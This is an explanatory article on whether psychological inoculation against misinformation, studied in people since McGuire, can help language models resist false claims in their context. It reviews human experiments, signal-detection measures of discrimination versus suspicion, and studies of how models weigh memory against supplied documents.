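# Can psychological inoculation against misinformation make language models resist false context?

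## False context, inoculation and how resistance is measured

Large language models answer questions partly from what they learned in training and partly from text supplied with the question. If that text contains a falsehood, the models often repeat it. Psychologists have studied a similar weakness in people since the early 1960s. One of their remedies, inoculation, prepares people for misinformation by showing them a weakened sample of it in advance. Researchers have recently begun trying it on models.

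False context can change a model's answer about a drug dose. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer, from a website that clinicians consult, was 30 mg. The model answered 20 mg without the reference text and 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the figure in the text to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

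A model given the 45 mg version can repeat the figure, correct it, flag the conflict or refuse to name a dose. GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to correct it, since its own answer of 20 mg was also wrong. Flagging the conflict means giving the document's figure and noting that other sources disagree, so that a nurse knows to check. The choice is hard because in the 30 mg version the document was right and the model was wrong. Ignoring all documents would have prevented the 45 mg error but left the model with its mistaken 20 mg. Wu and colleagues included correct documents in their test because a model can pass a test made only of wrong ones by disregarding whatever it reads.

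### Memory, context and the ways a false claim gets in

Parametric memory is what a model learned in training and can recall without being told. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that normally stop changing once training ends. Context is all the text in the model's input when it answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), includes in context the user's prompts, the earlier conversation, documents retrieved from the web and the output of tools. False context is a false or misleading claim anywhere in that text.

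The simplest source of false context is the user, who may state something false outright or ask a question with a false premise, a false claim that the question takes for granted. For example, if a model is asked "How should a patient split the 45 mg daily maximum?" and suggests morning and evening doses without questioning the maximum, it has accepted the false figure. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports a false premise in about 13% of 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

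False context can also come from documents. Many systems search for relevant pages and paste them into the context before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Those pages can be out of date, careless or planted, and the falsehood may be a single line in an otherwise sound text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test in which researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. A model that can use tools may act on a falsehood as well as repeat it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote false notices about payments, passwords and schedules and gave models simulated tools to act on them.

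A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's context and its parametric memory, or between two parts of the context. Xu and colleagues also count contradictions within memory, which appear when a model answers a reworded question differently. They trace conflicts between context and memory mainly to changes in the world since training and to misinformation in the context. The model should usually trust the document in the first case and its memory in the second, but the disagreement alone does not show which case applies.

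Whether a model should follow false context sometimes depends on the task. If a fraud investigator asks for a summary of a forged letter, the summary should contain the forged figures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) makes the point more generally with prompts that tell a model to answer only from the document or only from its own knowledge, so that the correct answer depends on the instruction. Without such an instruction, most of the five recent models in that study almost always followed a single document that contradicted their own knowledge.

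Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that retrieved text rarely contradicts what a model has learned, and that synthetic test sets exaggerate the importance of these conflicts. So a defence that makes a model distrust documents in general will mostly make it distrust documents that agree with what it has learned or add new information.

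### What inoculation consists of

Inoculation protects people from later persuasion by giving them a warning and a weakened, refuted example of the attack. The idea comes from vaccines, which can carry a virus too weak to make the patient ill but still prompt the body to produce antibodies against the full-strength virus. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that attaching a rebuttal weakens a false claim, so that it should provoke critical thought without persuading the reader. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, names two parts. A forewarning tells people that misleading content may follow, and a refuted example (also called refutational preemption) states the falsehood and explains why it is wrong. The forewarning is meant to produce what the theory calls threat, the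 recognition that one's position is open to attack. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests treating threat as a threshold, where enough of it triggers resistance and more does not necessarily increase it. An inoculation that covers methods common to many false claims, such as emotional manipulation or conspiratorial reasoning, instead of a single claim is a technique briefing. Prebunking is the broader term for countering misinformation before people meet it, usually by inoculation.

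All of these can be given to a model as text. For the olanzapine question, a forewarning could be one sentence in the prompt saying that some pages give altered doses. A refuted example could be a quoted page that gives 300 mg, followed by a note that this is ten times the maximum. A technique briefing could describe how forged medical advice imitates the tone of a hospital. Model immunization changes the model itself. Developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on false claims that are labelled false and paired with corrections. It is unclear whether the parts work for the same reasons as in people, or whether a model has anything that does the job of threat, which is a state of a person.

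### Hits, false alarms and two ways to accept fewer falsehoods

To measure resistance, a researcher shows a person or a model a mix of true and false claims and records which ones they accept. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and H is the share of true claims accepted. Accepting a false claim is a false alarm, and F is the share of false claims accepted. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the same terms for people, and calls rejecting a true claim a "miss" and rejecting a false one a "correct rejection".

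Two different things determine H and F. Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general lean towards accepting or rejecting claims, whether or not they are true. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates them with a simple picture. Every claim produces some amount of evidence that it is true. True claims produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two kinds form two overlapping bell curves along one line. Somewhere on the line is a cut-off, and the observer accepts whatever falls above it. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks, written d′ ("d-prime"). Response bias is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and its measure is the criterion, c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the standard formulas to language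 models:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, a rate of 0.84 becomes about +1 and a rate of 0.16 becomes about −1. The formulas come from setting the midpoint between the peaks at zero, so that true claims centre on +d′/2, false claims centre on −d′/2 and the cut-off lies at c. The peak for true claims is then d′/2 − c above the cut-off, so z(H) = d′/2 − c. Likewise, z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c. A positive c means a lean towards rejecting claims, and a negative c means a lean towards accepting them.

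Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and two developers each try to make it more resistant.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Blanket suspicion | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Real improvement | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |

Both developers can report that they halved the acceptance of falsehoods, from 40% to 20%, so a test that uses only false claims cannot separate their models. When true claims are added, the suspicious model distinguishes truth from falsehood exactly as well as the baseline did. Its cut-off for accepting a claim has risen by 0.59 standard deviations, so it now rejects 40 of every 100 true claims, up from 20. Psychologists disagree about whether inoculation games improve people's ability to tell true from false or only make them more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) take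 the sceptical side in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

In the last row c also changes, from −0.29 to 0, although the model accepts true claims as readily as before. This happens because c is measured relative to the midpoint between the two curves. If the false claims' curve moves down by 0.59 and nothing else changes, the midpoint drops by half that amount and lands exactly on the cut-off. A shift in c therefore does not prove that the observer has become more cautious, and it has to be read together with d′ and the two raw rates.

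Plain accuracy does not solve the problem, because it can hide the difference between the baseline and the suspicious model. On 100 true and 100 false claims, each gets 140 right, while the improved model gets 160. Accuracy also depends on the share of claims that are false. If 13 claims in 100 are false, roughly the share of false-premise questions that Wang and colleagues found, the baseline gets about 77 right, the improved model 80 and the suspicious model about 63, so suspicion has made the model worse at its ordinary work.

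Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues compared two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark about when to call a tool. Their accuracies, averaged over the two kinds of example, were 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models whether a photograph had been taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. They found that ranking the models by accuracy reversed their order because their response biases differed so much.

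Wang and colleagues found nearly extreme suspicion when they had models judge, one at a time, the assumptions behind questions about cancer. With no reference material, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rejected 97 of 100 false assumptions, which looks excellent on its own, but it accepted only 26 of 116 true ones. These counts give a d′ of about 1.12, hardly different from the imaginary baseline above, and a c of about +1.32. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct rejected all 100 false assumptions and accepted 20 of the true ones. Its F is zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham use for their own measure of bias, adds half a response to each count of acceptances and one to each total. The result then depends partly on the correction, so an exact d′ from such lopsided counts is not very reliable.

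### When answers come in degrees

Many studies use a rating scale, say from 1 to 7, instead of a yes-or-no answer. Each point on the scale can serve as a cut-off with its own H and F. Plotting H against F for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes AUC as the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one. Lowering all ratings by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so AUC stays the same.

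AUC also requires fewer assumptions. The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves have the same width. If they don't, d′ partly reflects response bias, which it is supposed to exclude. When the widths match, each measure can be converted into the other. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models tell human writing from AI writing, uses the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC). By this formula, the baseline and the suspicious model each have an AUC of about 0.78, and the improved model has an AUC of about 0.88.

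A language model that appears inclined to reject claims may only be biased towards the word "No". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question so that "No" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution came from this bias, while the other 12 stayed cautious with either wording. They could also shift a model's criterion, by altering its internal activations or training it further, with no significant change in its discrimination. A defence against false context might unintentionally have the same effect.

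Researchers also have to define what counts as accepting a claim. An answer that repeats the 45 mg figure accepts it, while a correction counts as rejection. So does a refusal to answer, which is scored as correct on the 45 mg page but as a miss on the 30 mg page. An answer that flags the discrepancy and reports both figures could be counted either way. Jeripity Venkata categorised answers that followed neither the document nor the model's memory separately, then reran the analysis counting them first as resistance and then as acceptance. For models with tools, actions may not match stated judgements. Kanaan and colleagues found models that rated a notice untrustworthy and then followed its instructions, and asking for the rating changed how often they did so. They therefore paired each of their 196 false notices with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation, and counted completed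 legitimate tasks as well as harmful ones.

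## What inoculation does for people

Inoculation theory began as an account of beliefs that almost nobody questions. William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, called such beliefs cultural truisms. One of his examples was that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. McGuire reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, so they hold truisms with great confidence but have no practice defending them. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to infection.

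On this account, people lack both the motivation and the arguments to defend a truism. When given more reasons to brush their teeth, they make little use of them because they see no need for them. An objection followed by a rebuttal should work better. The objection threatens the belief, which makes people look for ways to support it. The rebuttal makes that objection less convincing when they meet it again.

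### McGuire's experiment

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested the idea on 168 students with four health truisms. He told them they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read messages of about 600 words and underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph, which made them read closely and disguised the study's purpose. A supportive message gave two arguments for a belief. A refutational message raised two objections to it and rebutted both in detail. For the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, one objection was that so many check-ups would swamp medical facilities. The attack was another message of about the same length that presented two objections as findings of modern research. Some students saw the same objections as in their refutational message, and others saw new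 ones.

The students then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 for beliefs that no message had addressed and 9.94 after an attack alone. The table gives the averages after an attack for students who also read a defence. It combines defences read before the attack with those read after it, because the order made no significant difference.

| Defence | Attack repeats the refuted objections | Attack uses new objections |
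|---|---|---|
| Refutation only | 12.26 | 9.79 |
| Support only | not applicable | 10.49 |
| Both | 11.87 | 11.47 |

Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the objections it covered but none against new ones. Support alone made no significant difference. Students who read both messages kept most of their belief whichever objections they met, so the supportive arguments helped when paired with a refutation.

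Before any attack, the supportive message strengthened beliefs the most. Students who read only that message averaged 13.48, a point above the average for untouched beliefs, but their beliefs were poorly protected when attacked later. A lesson can therefore strengthen a belief without making it more resistant to attack, and a researcher who measures the belief only straight after the lesson will miss this.

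The failure against new objections surprised McGuire because refutation alone had worked against them in two earlier experiments. In those, the attack came two days or a week after the defence, but here it came immediately. He suggested that people who discover that a truism is vulnerable need time to think of arguments for it, and that the supportive message had supplied those arguments. If so, protection against new objections should grow for a while and then fade. McGuire did not vary the delay to test this.

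He also doubted that the results would hold for controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to collect supporting arguments, so supportive messages might help them more and refutation might add less. Much of the later research on misinformation concerns controversial subjects such as climate change and vaccines.

### The replication and the role of the warning

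*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment that McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis had used to introduce the theory, also in 1961. Students at three Dutch universities read essays about antibiotics and about investing in education, and two to seven days later they read attacks on beliefs about both topics. The final sample was 679 students. Their belief fell by 1.40 points after refutational essays, by 2.40 after supportive ones and by 2.22 if they had read neither kind.

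The averages of the inoculated and untreated groups differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. Psychologists call this measure d, which is different from the d′ of signal detection theory. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Some details make the benefit look smaller. The inoculated students started with slightly lower belief than the untreated ones, at 12.91 against 13.13, perhaps because they had just read objections. Their belief then fell by 0.82 points less, but it ended only 0.60 points higher, at 11.51 against 10.91. Inoculation also made no significant difference to the fall in belief about antibiotics, the topic that came from the original study. The researchers also excluded 188 people who rated either belief below 10 after the essays. If the refutational essays had persuaded some readers of the objections, this rule would have removed those readers from the comparison.

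According to Fransen and colleagues, a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which pooled the results of many studies, found that inoculation beat no treatment by about as much as in the replication, but that its advantage over supportive messages was less than half as large. Only about half of the studies compared inoculation with supportive messages, and the meta-analysis could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

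These experiments do not isolate the effect of the forewarning. McGuire's refutational message began by telling readers that they would occasionally hear misguided attacks on the belief, so everyone who read the rebuttals had also read a warning. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) notes that health campaigns also use warnings, for example to prepare adolescents for pressure to smoke or drink. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media, which named no particular falsehood, lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

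### From single claims to techniques

Refuting falsehoods one at a time requires knowing in advance which ones people will meet. Explaining a misleading technique might also protect people from falsehoods that nobody has written yet. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker tried this in 2017 by explaining how the tobacco industry had used fake experts. They found that the explanation protected people from a misleading petition about climate science.

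The best-known lesson of this kind is Bad News, a free browser game with more than a million players. Players try to gain followers and credibility by spreading misinformation on a simulated social network. The game rewards them for using six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025, *Re-examining the bad news game*). In the first study (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), about 14,000 volunteers rated headlines before and after playing. They rated the false headlines as less reliable afterwards, with an effect size of d = 0.52, but the study had no control group.

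*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports a randomised trial with an effect size of d = 0.60. The misleading headlines in the test differed from those in the game, so players had applied what they learned to new material. The protection from McGuire's refutations had not extended to new material when the attack came immediately.

Videos can reach many more people than a game. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five short animations, each about one manipulation technique. They tested the videos in randomised experiments, then showed them as YouTube advertisements to people who followed American political news. Some viewers answered a quiz question about the technique within 24 hours. *Prebunking misinformation techniques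 in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, those who had seen the video recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than the control group. The field study did not test whether viewers believed fewer false claims or continued to believe true ones.

Van der Linden and colleagues ran a similar test on Instagram, showing British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Its example was an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". A later poll with two options asked users to identify the manipulation in another headline. Of 403 people in the treatment group, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of 403 controls, who did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

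The difference is large, but factors other than the video could have contributed to it. Instagram's advertising system did not allow full randomisation, only people who had watched at least half of the video could enter the treatment group, and about 1% of users who saw the poll responded. The poll also contained only one headline, which was manipulative. Without a neutral headline, the researchers could not tell whether people had recognised the manipulation or had just learned to answer "emotional manipulation" every time.

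Fransen and colleagues object that these lessons are not inoculation in McGuire's sense. McGuire's method strengthens a belief people already hold, whereas a lesson on techniques teaches them to recognise suspicious messages. They add that people may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

To find out whether Bad News had only made players more suspicious, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five studies of it and of Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, looking at ratings of true and false headlines together. When the two kinds of headline were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling true from false. Players judged more headlines to be false, including true ones.

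For the trial by Basol and colleagues, the reanalysis gave a d of 0.09 for discrimination, which is not statistically significant, and 0.47 for the shift towards rejecting headlines. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants also rated three true posts, but the original article did not report those ratings.

The first Bad News study did find a small improvement in discrimination (d = 0.17), which Seabrooke and colleagues attribute to the headlines. The researchers had invented the false ones, while the two true ones had been widely covered in the news, and players rated them near the top of the scale even before the game. Players who grew more suspicious would probably still have trusted news they already knew to be true, so suspicion alone could have looked like better judgement.

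Graham and colleagues tested the game on 353 Canadian undergraduates and also found more rejection with little or no change in discrimination. They note that players may have found the posts less believable or may only have started using the rating scale differently, and the ratings cannot show which.

One study with a clearly better result came from India. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in 2023, and a reanalysis of their data gave a d of 0.45 for discrimination. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier to sort. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. The average AUC was about 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and response bias did not change significantly either. They planned the sample to detect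 a d of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Defenders of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori et al., 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias.

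Sample size can explain part of the disagreement. Many of the Bad News studies used very few headlines, which makes each person's score extremely rough. With two true and six false headlines, a person's AUC is based on only 12 pairs of a true and a false headline. Among the papers from 2019 to 2023 in Seabrooke and colleagues' list, ten effect sizes for discrimination come from people who had played the game. All ten are positive, but only three are statistically significant and several are close to zero. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the results of individual studies and the overall pattern together and can detect a small effect that most of the separate studies miss.

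That doesn't explain why the shift towards rejection disappeared, since it was often larger than the change in discrimination. Repeated testing may account for some of it. In a 2021 experiment, a control group that hadn't played Bad News also became more inclined to reject headlines (d = 0.55). Comparing players with controls removes such changes, but if researchers only compare players' ratings before and after the game, the changes are counted as effects of the game. But the controls hardly shifted in the trial by Basol and colleagues, so repeated testing can't be the whole explanation.

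The choice of test items probably matters more. Simchon and colleagues included experiments with videos, whereas the 2023 reanalysis covered only games. The videos teach people to notice a manipulation technique, and some of the tests ask them to separate posts that use it from neutral posts. People can get better at spotting the technique without getting better at judging whether a claim is true. Real news is harder to separate this way, because reputable newspapers also publish polarising coverage and an emotional headline can be accurate. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2024 that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people tell true from false headlines only when they also received a prompt to think about accuracy.

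Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Sander van der Linden, whom a Boston Review essay on his book *Foolproof* calls the most influential modern proponent of inoculation theory, co-wrote the larger analysis. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from its authors' own extended research group. He praises the open data and the preregistration (committing to methods beforehand), but notes that pooling the experiments cannot remove any flaw they share, such as test items with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood. The critics have developed a competing method that trains people with examples and feedback instead of explicit rules.

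A third analysis, still a preprint, supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which can compare several treatments at once even if no study tested them together. It uses individual responses from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false, but no better at telling true information from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, without shifting their bias toward either answer. The sample is nearly as large as that of Simchon and colleagues, so sample size alone does not explain the disagreement.

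Lessons on misinformation techniques seem to help people recognise those techniques, at least for a while. The evidence that the lessons help people tell true news from false is weaker, and any benefit is probably small.

Adding feedback to inoculation games may improve their results. Seabrooke and colleagues cite three experiments by Leder and colleagues on games with practice questions that told players whether their answers were right. In the most favourable experiment, with 882 participants, players got better at telling true headlines from false ones (d = 0.19) and became slightly more willing to accept headlines. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News on its own gives too little practice in recognising true news.

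They also discuss a Swedish classroom study in which students' average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played the game, but dismiss the effect as negligible because the reported d was only 0.06. A d that small would require the scores to vary more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 1 with averages this high, so the improvement was probably larger than they suggest. However, the study had no control group, so the game may not have caused the improvement.

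### Other outcomes and other topics

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a broader meta-analysis that covers refutations of particular claims as well as lessons on techniques. It combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation increased the difference between people's willingness to share true and false information (d = 0.18), but only eight of the studies measured this, and 35 of the 42 measured effects immediately after the lesson. Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the game studies also included in the 2023 reanalysis, Lu and colleagues found that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news. The two meta-analyses therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

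In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one treatment encouraged people to consider accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers sorted the test statements by whether they were true and whether they favoured climate action or delay. The treatment slightly improved people's judgement of false statements that favoured delay, by about 0.11 standard deviations, but did not help with false statements that favoured action. It had practically no effect on how people judged true statements, so it did not make them more suspicious in general.

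### How quickly the effect fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed a total of 11,759 participants for about a month. The inoculations were a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game and a video about emotional language. Some participants received a further lesson, called a booster, eight or nine days after the original one. The table shows the effect sizes (d) compared with people who received no inoculation.

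| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | not given here | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The rows use different measures, so the immediate effects do not show which format works best. The text experiment asked people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read the inoculation, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition, so the text had informed them as well as protecting them. The game experiment measured only how reliable people found misleading posts, so it does not show whether they had become more discerning or more suspicious.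 The video experiment compared judgements of manipulative and neutral posts.

The text lost almost half of its effect in about a week and then declined more slowly. Maertens and colleagues say this resembles an ordinary forgetting curve, and they see no sign of the initial growth in resistance that McGuire predicted. Their experiments do not test his prediction directly, because he expected resistance to new objections against a truism to grow, while people in the text experiment faced the same petition that the inoculation had prepared them for.

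The video kept more of its effect, with 78% left after 29 days. This does not match the statement in the article's discussion section that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks. On Instagram, van der Linden and colleagues found a 22-percentage-point difference between the treatment and control groups five months after the video. They could not tell whether the same people had answered both polls, and far fewer people responded in the treatment group than in the control group in the second poll. More motivated viewers may have been more likely to answer.

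McGuire's theory would explain fading as a loss of motivation, since people stop feeling that their belief is under threat. Maertens and colleagues propose that people mainly forget the lesson. In their experiments, scores on a memory test about the lesson predicted resistance better than self-reported motivation did. Boosters improved memory in the text and game experiments but had no effect on motivation. If forgetting is the main problem, a developer can avoid it in a language model by putting the lesson in every prompt, although the model may still not use it.

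The strongest test of the memory account compared three boosters for the video. One group watched the original video again, another watched a reminder of how to spot emotional language, and the last watched a reminder that misinformation is a threat. The threat reminder improved neither motivation nor memory, and left the effect at 0.26, about the same as without a booster. The reminder about spotting emotional language had the largest effect, at 0.44, higher than the effect immediately after the original video.

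But memory does not fully explain that difference. People who watched the whole video again remembered slightly more than those who saw the short reminder, yet their effect was only 0.25. The reminder may have helped people apply the lesson in ways the memory test did not capture. Boosters also had no clear benefit in some comparisons. After 29 days, people who had read the climate text twice did not differ significantly from those who had read it once. A second version of Bad News improved players' memory of the game but did not significantly change how they rated misinformation.

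## How a model chooses between its memory and its context

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on both its training and the text in its context. If a document in the context claims that the capital of Poland is London, the document makes "London" more probable, while training favors "Warsaw". Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the conflict may come up in that reasoning, but they generate it in the same way.

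### Two early studies that seemed to disagree

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name of the same type. Models still gave the original answer about 47% of the time, so at most 53% of their answers followed the text. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time, which is at least 43 percentage points more often. Jeripity Venkata, who tries to reconcile the two results, puts the gap at 49 points, but that figure comes from subtracting the 47% of answers that kept to memory from the 96% that followed the text.

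Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, including any clues to the right answer. If an article about *The Dark Knight* names the wrong director but adds that he also made *Inception*, the text still points to Christopher Nolan. A passage written from scratch for the wrong answer has no such clues. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by varying the fluency of the text, and the two earlier studies also used different models.

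In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong capital, and then replaced it with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that made the same claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer than the single sentence did, by 19 points in the median model.

Extra text can have this effect even if it is irrelevant. When the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the rate at which Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, gave the false answer rose from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by up to 39 percentage points, so the content of the coherent passage probably matters in those models.

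### How well the model knows the fact

A model should be harder to mislead about things it knows well. Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, using Wikipedia page views to roughly estimate how often each subject had appeared in training. The models saw a one-sentence document with a wrong answer under three conditions. In the first, the document came directly before the question. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the user told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

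| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 41% |

When the models saw the document alone, the subject's popularity made little difference except for Llama. Popularity mattered more when the models had already given their own answers. GPT-5.5 then switched to the document's answer for 95% of the least-viewed subjects and 71% of the most-viewed ones, while Llama switched for 85% and 54%. Gemini nearly always switched. The article's discussion section mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's 95% figure for well-known facts.

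The high rates partly reflect missing knowledge. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer in memory. It is also unclear whether the models were more resistant in the second condition because they had already committed to an answer or because the user had said that the new source disagreed.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked what their models could recall without a false sentence in the context. Some of the smaller models could not name the author of a single book in the test, so their acceptance of false authors shows only that they had no correct answer to recall. Larger models generally relied more on memory. 17 of the 31 models also relied on memory more often for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this pattern, perhaps because it was trained on so much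 text that it could recall even rarely mentioned countries well.

How often a fact changes may matter too. Augenstein reports that false text more easily overrode facts that never change than facts that change over time or are in dispute, whereas a careful reader would hold on to the unchanging facts more firmly. In that work, changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no effect of how often editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But most of the facts in that test were stable, and the count covered edits to the whole entry, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

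Memory also affects how well a model uses a text that doesn't contradict anything it remembers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, by up to about 16 points for one type of question. The models' wrong answers were rarely the real-world answers from the original excerpts. Familiar material therefore seems to help a model follow a text in some way beyond supplying a stored answer.

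### Plausibility and the task

GPT-4o repeated a false olanzapine dose of 45 mg but not one of 300 mg. Across their *ClashEval* test, Wu and colleagues also found that models adopted a figure less often the further it was from the truth.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied how the plausibility of longer passages affects a model's answers. They first recorded what each model believed, counting only answers that it gave consistently when they reworded the question. They then showed the model passages that agreed with that belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that the pull of Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored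 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones.

The last figure does not measure how often the model accepted a falsehood. An answer counted as correct if it matched the model's earlier belief, and the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. GPT-5.2 may sometimes have given a defensible answer from the passage, though it still erred by using a passage it had been told to ignore.

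GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error when told to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Conflict hardly mattered when the models only had to copy out a sentence. Sun and colleagues also tried repeating the passage and asking for a rationale. Both made models rely more on the passage, which helped when they were supposed to answer from it and hurt when they were supposed to answer from memory.

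Jeripity Venkata found that instructions had an even stronger effect. All five models gave the document's answer essentially every time when told to use only the document, but three of them almost never gave it when told to use their own knowledge. The article reports 6% to 71% for the second instruction, but these figures leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory. The table above uses the rates over all 100 answers, which come from the article's breakdown by popularity. About half of Gemini's answers matched neither source, so a model that resisted the document did not always recall the right fact.

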